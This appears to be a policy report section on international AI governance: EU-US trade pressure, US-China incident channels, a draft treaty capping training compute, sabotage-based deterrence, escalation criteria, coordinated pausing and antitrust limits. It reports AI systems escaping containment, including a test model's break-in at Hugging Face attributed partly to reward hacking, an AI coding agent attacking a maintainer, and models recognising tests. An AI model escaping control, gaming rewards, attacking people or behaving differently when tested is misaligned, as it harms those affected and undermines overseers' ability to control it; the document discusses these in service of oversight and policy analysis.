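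The European Union can put direct pressure on American AI developers because they want to sell there, but the US government can retaliate on their behalf. In February 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. In December 2025, after the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, the US trade representative named European companies that could face restrictions, including the AI developer Mistral. The State Department then barred five Europeans from entering the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had overseen EU technology policy.

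Those disputes concerned online content and competition, but the same Commission enforces the AI Act. The Commission's record so far suggests that American objections can delay a decision without preventing it. In September 2025 the EU's trade commissioner reportedly held up a fine against Google because of trade negotiations with Washington. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine within days. Two months later it proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. European companies had also asked for a delay, and the proposal left the main duties of frontier developers in place.

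Retaliation can easily cost Europe more than a fine brings in. The maximum fine on Anthropic would be about $2 billion at its current revenue. EU countries exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so an extra US tariff of one percentage point would raise about €5 billion a year if trade stayed the same. American importers would pay part of that, and the EU does not enforce its laws to make money. But the Commission answers to 27 governments, some of whose economies depend heavily on exports.

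The US government may find it harder to object to the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic than to earlier cases. The break-ins also alarmed American officials, and the Trump administration had itself cut off Anthropic's models in June over a much smaller danger. If the Commission opens proceedings, the American response will show whether the two governments can keep AI safety separate from their other technology disputes.

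### What the United States and China have agreed

Neither the United States nor China has that kind of market power over the other's leading AI developers, so they have to negotiate. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* notes that little further cooperation on AI followed. In May 2026 Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start government talks on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state groups.

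Trump and Xi went further in Washington in September, agreeing on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

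The incident channel could be useful in a case like the Hugging Face break-in. Suppose an American developer's test model escaped and got into a Chinese power company's computers. Chinese officials might take it for an American attack and prepare to respond. A prompt message explaining what had happened, with technical details they could check, might prevent that. But American officials would have to know about the escape first, and OpenAI missed or dismissed several early signs of its own model's escape.

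The channel's rules are still unclear. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. A stolen model and an AI-assisted intrusion might both qualify, but a government that had ordered the intrusion would be unlikely to report it. The two governments had apparently not published answers by early December.

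Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he said in a Fox News interview that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together.

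After the meeting, Bessent announced a further understanding that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he considered it one of the trip's main achievements. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that it appeared in no written statement from the talks. Without a text, each government can decide for itself what counts as a major operation, and whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds counts as involved.

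Disputes elsewhere in the relationship can also disrupt the talks. The US restriction on remote access to AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, and China threatened countermeasures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes the economist Guo Shan, who thought AI safety talks had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Beijing could see an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom to talk to.

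By late 2026, the two governments had made joint statements and agreed on a way to warn each other, but had set no reciprocal limits on research. The most promising item for laboratories was a plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which Bessent mentioned before the Shenzhen meeting. Common tests would not oblige anyone to stop, but the two sides could hardly agree on a limit if they measured danger differently. Bessent also maintained that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American developers to keep their lead, which is an argument against slowing down.

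### The United Nations and the AI summits

The United Nations is trying to give governments a common account of the dangers. In February 2026 its General Assembly voted 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, to appoint 40 experts to three-year terms on a scientific panel on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres said the members would serve in their personal capacity, in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The panel is partly modeled on the UN's climate panel, according to TRT World's *UN steps in to help governments regulate AI*.

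The UN scientific panel published a preliminary report on July 1, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence about AI is clear. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's chairs, said that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

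Neither the panel nor the dialogue can order a laboratory to do anything. The WHO had no power over Rebrikov either, but its advice was useful to a Russian regulator that was willing to refuse him. The UN panel could help in the same way if it named specific kinds of AI research that governments should not yet allow. An American regulator would be less likely to cite the panel, since the US government voted against creating it. New chairs were already preparing the second dialogue by November, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urged them to base it on the panel's work.

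A separate series of AI summits began in Britain in 2023, when the United States and China signed a declaration on the risks of AI. At the Paris summit in 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 is voluntary and does not limit what a laboratory may develop. The commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024 are still the summits' most concrete result for developers.

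### A draft treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published the full text of a possible treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls on states to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every mental task until it can be done safely, which the researchers think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, because if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

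The draft limits the number of computing operations that a developer may use to train a model.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
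| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, but no developer could train a new one at that scale.

The limit on clusters makes the limits on training enforceable. Sixteen H100s running at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate they would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years, though in practice both would take longer. Anyone who wanted to break the upper limit quickly would need a bigger cluster, which inspectors should already know about. The US rule on remote access to chips allows a Chinese customer about 47 times as much computing power.

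The draft also restricts research, because better methods would gradually make a limit on computing ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates as high as a factor of 60 a year, which would shorten the time to about 14 months.

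An international technical body would classify some research as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could do controlled research under monitoring, but states could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. The restrictions would cover better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of training large models across many small sites, and improvements in AI chips. Work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal as long as it did not advance general AI abilities.

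In the United States, the ban on teaching and publishing would face the same constitutional objections as secrecy rules, and a treaty cannot override the Constitution. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they consider it unavoidable here.

#### Disputes and enforcement

A state accused of breaking the draft treaty would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The treaty's executive council, initially just the United States and China, could then order an inspection, and the accused state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council could act only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country run its own checks, including satellite surveillance and other intelligence work.

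If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require a state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft would let states sabotage a prohibited project or use military force against it, even if the country concerned had not joined the treaty. A state that took either step would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and stop once those conditions were met. The country under attack might not believe that it would stop.

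No major government wants this treaty, and Scher and colleagues agree that the political will for it does not exist. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures. The incident channel between the United States and China could be one of these. They expect attitudes to change if leaders come to believe there is even a 10% chance of human extinction. Many governments and developers doubt that the danger is so high, and the treaty's burdens would be hard to justify at a much lower estimate.

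Critics also fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, possibly in the hands of fewer than ten people. That supports the treaty only if it would prevent superintelligence. If it failed, governments would have both the surveillance powers and the dangerous AI.

### Verifying limits on research

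Research ideas are harder for inspectors to track than chips because an idea can fit in a notebook. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide.

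But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers need much more computing to test them at that scale. The relevant people are also few, probably tens of thousands at most. Scher lists 28 ways to detect or discourage forbidden work. Some target secret projects, while others apply to organisations that have declared themselves, to known chips, or to the spread of dangerous models and methods.

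Whistleblowers are near the top of Scher's list. The US securities regulator pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar programme for AI research could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Treaty inspectors could work full time inside the riskiest organisations, as inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Another method is to test new models for improvements that their developers cannot attribute to approved research.

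Other methods are less convincing. Lie detectors are unreliable for screening people, though Scher suggests that even a weak signal could prompt a closer look. AI systems could check a company's code and report only violations, which would protect trade secrets. But inspectors would have to be sure that the company had disclosed all its code and that nobody could fool the checking system. The treaty banning chemical weapons allows short-notice inspections that states cannot refuse, yet no state has ever requested one. Governments may be reluctant to use such a power.

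A ban may work without perfect detection, because most scientists and investors obey the law. Scher's rough guess is that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, which is a crude assumption, better methods would take at least 40 years to defeat the training limit instead of four. The actual delay would depend heavily on whether the few who continued were unusually talented or had a government behind them.

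Barnett, who also works at MIRI, describes how such a system could fail. Researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. A government might keep inspectors out of its military data centres, and its rivals would then suspect a secret project even if none existed. AI systems that can do AI research are an even greater problem, because interviews and employment records would no longer show who was doing the work. Nobody could verify that a developer had deleted every copy of such a system. Barnett therefore wants governments to prepare restrictions before anyone builds one.

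### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A rival state might threaten to disable a dangerous project without waiting for a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

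"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a country racing to superintelligence would threaten its rivals, because it could dominate them if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals would therefore rather sabotage the project than let it finish. If every government expects sabotage, none has much reason to race.

The escalation ladder described by Hendrycks and colleagues starts with spying on the project. A state could then secretly interfere with it so that training fails or produces a poor model. The next step is an open cyberattack on the data centre or its power supply, followed by a physical attack on them. At the top of the ladder, the state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, but they also recommend building data centres far from cities to protect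 civilians if one did take place.

#### Can a rival see what is happening?

Deterrence of this kind works only if each side can see what the other is building. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that it also requires a developer's defences to be strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing its models, but weak enough for a rival government to watch the project and damage it. Improving security against theft could therefore make a rival more nervous.

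Hendrycks and colleagues reply that most AI companies are currently easy to spy on. The largest data centres are also hard to hide, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long. They would add inspections, possibly by AI systems that report only whether a site is obeying the rules. Their argument is persuasive as long as frontier training needs many thousands of chips in one place. It is less persuasive for research that needs few chips, or for AI systems doing research in a data centre that also serves ordinary customers.

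#### Could a state attack by mistake?

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose that five of 100 large AI projects are attempts at dominance, and that spies identify 90% of those five but also wrongly suspect 10% of the other 95. They would flag 14 projects on average, and about two-thirds of those would be harmless. A government that sabotaged every suspect would mostly be attacking ordinary research, and the victims might retaliate.

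Secret sabotage also makes the other side more likely to misjudge what happened. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider an advantage because it gives saboteurs cover. But a developer might then blame a rival for an ordinary failure, or fail to notice real sabotage, in which case the sabotage would not deter it.

They propose making the ladder common knowledge in advance, so that a state can recognise a limited attack as limited. They also propose developing better cyberattacks, to avoid the need for missiles. These measures should reduce the risk of a wider war but cannot remove it, particularly if a state mistakes an attack on a data centre for the start of one. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in such a world as high.

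#### Where is the red line?

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state should expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. The most nervous government would then set the limit for everyone, and might not announce it in advance. A laboratory could cross that limit without knowing it, or stop well short of it and still be attacked.

The paper suggests one possible line, between today's AI-assisted research and a fully autonomous "intelligence recursion", in which a large population of AI systems designs its own successors. A developer is likely to move from one to the other gradually, as Anthropic's account of its own work suggests, and outsiders would struggle to tell when it had crossed the line. Hendrycks and colleagues would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which could distinguish destabilising projects from everyday services.

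"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the very abilities that would trigger it, and because states would cheat on any treaty without verification and the threat of force. MIRI's draft treaty, published eight months later, includes both, so the two proposals have more in common than their disagreement suggests. Under the draft treaty, states agree on numerical limits first and use sabotage only against those who break them, whereas under mutual assured AI malfunction the threat of sabotage comes first and is supposed to push states towards an agreement.

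The treaty's order is safer, because a developer could know which training run might provoke an attack, but it requires the United States and China to agree on far more than they have so far. Hendrycks and colleagues maintain that the threat of sabotage already exists, whether or not anyone announces it. If they are right, even governments that oppose the idea would benefit from telling one another which projects they would not tolerate.

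## Deciding when to step up and when to step down

If rival governments told one another which AI projects they would not tolerate, they would still have to agree on what counts as evidence of such a project. The same problem arises at every step of an escalation ladder. Those applying pressure need to know what justifies a harsher measure, and the laboratory needs to know what will end the pressure.

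### What should trigger a harsher step

Four kinds of event can justify more pressure, and each calls for a different response.

| Event | What it establishes | A proportionate next step |
|---|---|---|
| Failed test | The model can do something dangerous | Hold that model, and have someone else repeat the test |
| Incident | Safeguards have failed in practice | Contain the model, then examine similar work |
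| Refusal of access | Outsiders cannot judge the danger | Make the request binding |
| Broken commitment | The laboratory's promises are weak evidence | Replace the promise with an enforceable condition |

A refusal of access is the hardest response to interpret, because the laboratory may be hiding a danger or only protecting trade secrets. It justifies demanding information more forcefully, but not penalizing the laboratory for a danger that nobody has shown.

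Broken commitments have had few consequences so far. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that eight of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published the safety frameworks they promised, including all three Chinese signatories. A company can instead revise a commitment openly, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. METR's policy director worried that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

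### Sorting incidents and preparing for them

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. Officials first ask whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether the incident is within their remit. They then look for three dangers that justify escalation before anyone has confirmed harm: help with weapons of mass destruction, the loss of a model's weights to outsiders, and a developer's loss of control over a model. For other incidents, they check for a pattern of related cases, rate the harm on a five-level scale, and consider whether it could cross borders or become irreversible. The last criterion covers near misses. Officials then escalate, alert other governments or take no international action.

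The early triggers matter because a developer often cannot see the harm that follows. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer may know about the theft but not what the thief does next. The World Health Organization similarly requires governments to report even a single case of smallpox.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. One alert concerned an AI coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The sample is small, and other assessors might have classified some cases differently.

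China's emergency law divides the work into four phases. Officials first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for warning signs, then deal with the emergency itself, and finally repair the damage. Zhang and colleagues argue that safety frameworks belong in the first two, with regular tests of whether a model is approaching a threshold.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how the two approaches differ. Under the eight criteria, the break-in would probably have justified escalation once OpenAI knew it had lost control of its models, even though nobody was hurt. Under the four-phase model, OpenAI should have acted on the alerts in May and June with a response it had already prepared, and after the break-in it should have reviewed what had failed without assigning blame.

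The criteria are more useful for deciding when to involve other governments, while the phases are more useful for deciding what to prepare. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether regulators or developers should set the thresholds. Neither approach treats refusing access as a trigger, so a ladder of pressure on laboratories has to add that trigger.

Triggers based on single events also work badly when small failures happen all the time. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by its AI agents, or roughly 21,000, far too many for officials to investigate individually. For continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal rate and escalating when the rate rises abnormally, much as banks monitor fraud. The same method would suit blocked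 decisions.

### Who judges, and on what evidence

The developer usually has the best evidence about its models, but also the most to lose if it finds that one has crossed a threshold. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning the race and objected to letting the industry police itself.

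Whether a laboratory has crossed a threshold can depend on who judges it, as a dispute in November 2026 showed. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate ranged from about 1.3 to three times the earlier rate. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety framework, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

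Anthropic had also redacted much of METR's evidence. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both are good reasons to withhold details from the public, but not from a regulator that has to decide whether the company crossed the threshold.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of judge. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed a shared speed limit based on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first phase of training, so lower is better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 that this measure misses much of what later training adds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 versus 0.902) but also scored lower on Anthropic's index of general capability (137 versus 149). A limit set at 0.89 would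 have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and evidence of how much AI speeds up research. Several measures are harder to manipulate than one, but they can give conflicting results, which someone outside the company then has to weigh.

Dividing the work would help. Independent evaluators could establish what a model can do, a regulator could decide how to respond, and a court could review the decision. Amodei has supported mandatory testing, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of seeking rules that protect Anthropic's dominance. Independent evaluators and a court would make it harder for any company to use the rules to protect its dominance.

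### Who has to prove what

The evidence needed for a measure should depend on how much the measure costs and how easily officials can reverse it. As an invented example, suppose a short pause costs a developer $1 billion and would prevent a disaster costing $100 billion. The pause is worth imposing if the chance of the disaster is above 1%. A permanent ban that costs $50 billion would need a chance above 50%, so a suspicion strong enough to justify the pause may not justify the ban.

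Before a laboratory reaches a written threshold, officials should have to justify intervening. Once it may have crossed the threshold, the laboratory should have to show that its safeguards are adequate. Both leading developers have accepted something like this. Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold, and OpenAI treated Astra similarly. But no laboratory can prove that a model will never cause harm, so officials have to state which test results would be good enough.

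### Coordinated pausing

If only one developer stops after a failed test, its rivals may soon build a model with the same dangerous ability. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that all frontier developers stop related work whenever one of their models fails an agreed test.

Suppose a new model helps testers design a dangerous pathogen. Its developer stops training it, keeps it off the market and restricts access to similar models already in use. It then notifies its rivals, directly or through someone else, and they do the same with their own similar models. None of them publishes related research. The developer isolates the new model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold.

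Alaga and Schuett described four versions.

| Version | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides when they can resume |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody formally, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, with penalties under a contract | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests every developer's models | The auditor |
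| Legal requirement | A regulator that can impose fines | The regulator |

They thought the mutual auditor was the most promising version in the near term, and wanted governments to eventually require pausing by law. METR now has staff or projects at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is the closest thing to a mutual auditor. But neither company is known to have agreed to stop work if METR objects, and Anthropic's confidentiality rules would prevent METR's embedded team from warning a rival.

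Coordinated pausing has serious problems. Alaga and Schuett did not define how similar two models must be for a pause to cover both. A leading developer might exaggerate a danger to hold back rivals, or one that has fallen behind might do so to catch up. Developers might also keep improving their methods during a pause, then make a sudden leap when they resume large training runs. The benefits are still theoretical, because no group of frontier developers has tried the full scheme. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were individual decisions.

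Some developers may be willing to slow down together. The law and national security publication Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner".

### The antitrust obstacle

Antitrust law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, because customers then get fewer or worse products. An agreement to delay better AI models could look much like this.

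In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei called for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to a slowdown that would make paid subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also cited the July "Pacing the Frontier" statement as an early sign of coordination. They want to represent paid subscribers across the country.

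According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation. Their main difficulty is proving that the companies had an agreement. Public support for the same idea from several executives is weaker evidence than a shared plan to delay particular models would be, and both Anthropic and OpenAI released new models later that month.

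Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because the companies have to pay lawyers and hand over documents if the case proceeds. Felstead (2025) had already warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny might deter developers from cooperation that clearly benefits the public.

Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. They may both be right, since rivals can share test methods at little legal risk, while agreeing to stop training is much riskier.

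When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Another article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could announce in such guidance that they will judge honest safety research under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Courts condemn some other agreements, such as price-fixing, without weighing their benefits.

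Guidance would be quicker than a new law and harder to abuse than a broad exemption. But it would not stop customers from suing, and customers brought the September case. Courts applying the rule of reason also mainly count benefits to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would endanger public safety. Guidance would therefore help most with joint testing and warnings. An agreement to stop training probably needs protection from Congress, or a regulator that orders the pause.

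Until then, Alaga and Schuett suggest that each developer make its own commitment to pause without discussing it with rivals. An independent auditor could pass on warnings about failed tests without revealing trade secrets. Developers should also avoid retaliating against a rival that refuses to take part.

### What happens while officials decide

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and a model's limit is the length at which it succeeds half the time. The best public models had reached about 27 hours.

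| Process | Time taken | Growth in task length | 27 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency halt under ARI's proposal | 72 hours | 1.02 times | 27.5 hours |
| Dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 | 18 days | 1.1 times | 30 hours |
| Longest review under the American AI Security Act | 60 days | 1.5 times | 39 hours |
| Five-month inquiry | 5 months | 2.6 times | 71 hours |
| New law | 1 year | 10 times | 272 hours |

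An 18-day dispute changes little, but after a five-month inquiry officials may be judging a model that is no longer the most capable. By the end of December, the European Commission will have spent about five months on the summer's break-ins.

By the same formula, a regulator that needs five months to act should set its warning level at about 38% of the task length it considers dangerous. If it also tests models only once every three months, up to eight months could pass between a model reaching the warning level and the regulator acting, so the warning level should be about 21%.

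These figures measure the length of tasks, and a model that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as harmful. Some dangerous abilities may appear suddenly. Developers' unreleased models may also be ahead of the public ones, which would leave officials less time than they would expect from the table.

Preparing responses in advance saves much of this time. As Zhang and colleagues note, people can agree on the safeguards a given ability would require even if they disagree about how soon the danger will arrive.

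A developer can also make a pause less disruptive by planning for it. Alaga and Schuett advise having other projects ready to use the idle chips and not promising customers specific release dates. Cloud providers could write pauses into their contracts so that they can restrict a developer's computing power without negotiating first. Governments can draft shutdown orders and rehearse them with companies. Without rehearsal, officials may learn only during an emergency that a hospital depends on the model.

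### Conditions for stepping down

A laboratory should be told in writing what will end the pressure. The condition should specify the safeguard, the test, the person who will judge the result and the date of the decision. If it says only "improve your safeguards", officials can always ask for more. The terms on which Lutnick lifted Anthropic's export controls fell well short of this standard.

Alaga and Schuett would make the test for resuming work harder than the test that caused the pause. Otherwise, a developer could make a small change, barely pass and fail again a week later. They would also use more varied tests, because a developer may train a model to pass a familiar one. As Kaplan noted, models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so a model may look safer in tests than it is.

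An independent test also has to be large enough. If evaluators run 300 realistic trials and the model never tries to escape, they can be 95% confident that it would try in fewer than about 1% of such trials. That might be enough for a small experiment, but Anthropic has had more than 30,000 agents running at once, according to Infobae. If 1% of them tried to escape, there would be about 300 attempts. Evaluators would need about 90,000 trials without an escape attempt to be equally confident that the rate is no more than one in 30,000 tasks.

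Partial relief lets a laboratory resume safer work before it can meet the demanding standard for full relief. Officials could first allow a restricted model back for approved customers, as they did with Mythos 5 in June, then allow wider use after a month without serious problems. They could also limit the size of the first training run after a pause, which would reduce the risk of a sudden leap in capability. If the model fails again, officials can withdraw the latest permission without returning to a complete ban.

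The pressure should also have an end date. If a temporary order expires unless officials renew it, they must regularly explain why the danger remains. For a model that has already caused serious harm, it makes more sense to keep the order until the developer passes the test, and to give officials a guaranteed deadline for judging the result.

### How pressure can displace the danger

A developer may respond to pressure by changing where or how it does dangerous work. For example, Kaplan expects that if governments limit pre-training, developers will rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Badly designed rewards can train the model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want. OpenAI partly blamed such training for the Hugging Face break-in.

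Moving a whole frontier developer abroad would be difficult, because it needs large data centres and specialised staff. The greater danger is that foreign rivals catch up while the developer pauses. Alaga and Schuett thought any American pause would be too short for this to matter much. Chinese models are estimated to be about seven months behind, so a pause of one or two months would use up only part of the lead. A much longer pause would need China's cooperation.

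Pressure can also make laboratories report less. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers can see most early signs of danger but have the least reason to disclose them. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $50 million in delays, and the developer has a 10% chance of being caught if it stays silent. Getting caught would have to cost more than $500 million for reporting to be cheaper. If whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to 50%, that threshold would fall to $100 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is far below either figure. Regulators can also make reporting less risky, as the EU's code of practice does by stating that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

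Keeping a model for internal use may be the easiest way to avoid pressure. Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies.

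OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The Hugging Face break-in supports Anthropic's point about internal use. A developer can also use a withheld model to build its successor, and outsiders may not notice how fast the developer is advancing. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic depended partly on data from unreleased models.

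Rules that apply only to release can encourage developers to withhold their most dangerous models and use them internally, where fewer people can check them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Kaplan also favours a delay before a developer uses a new frontier model to build the next one. To remove the advantage of withholding a model, regulators would have to apply the same tests and reporting duties to internal use as to release, and start the delay only after the model had passed the tests.
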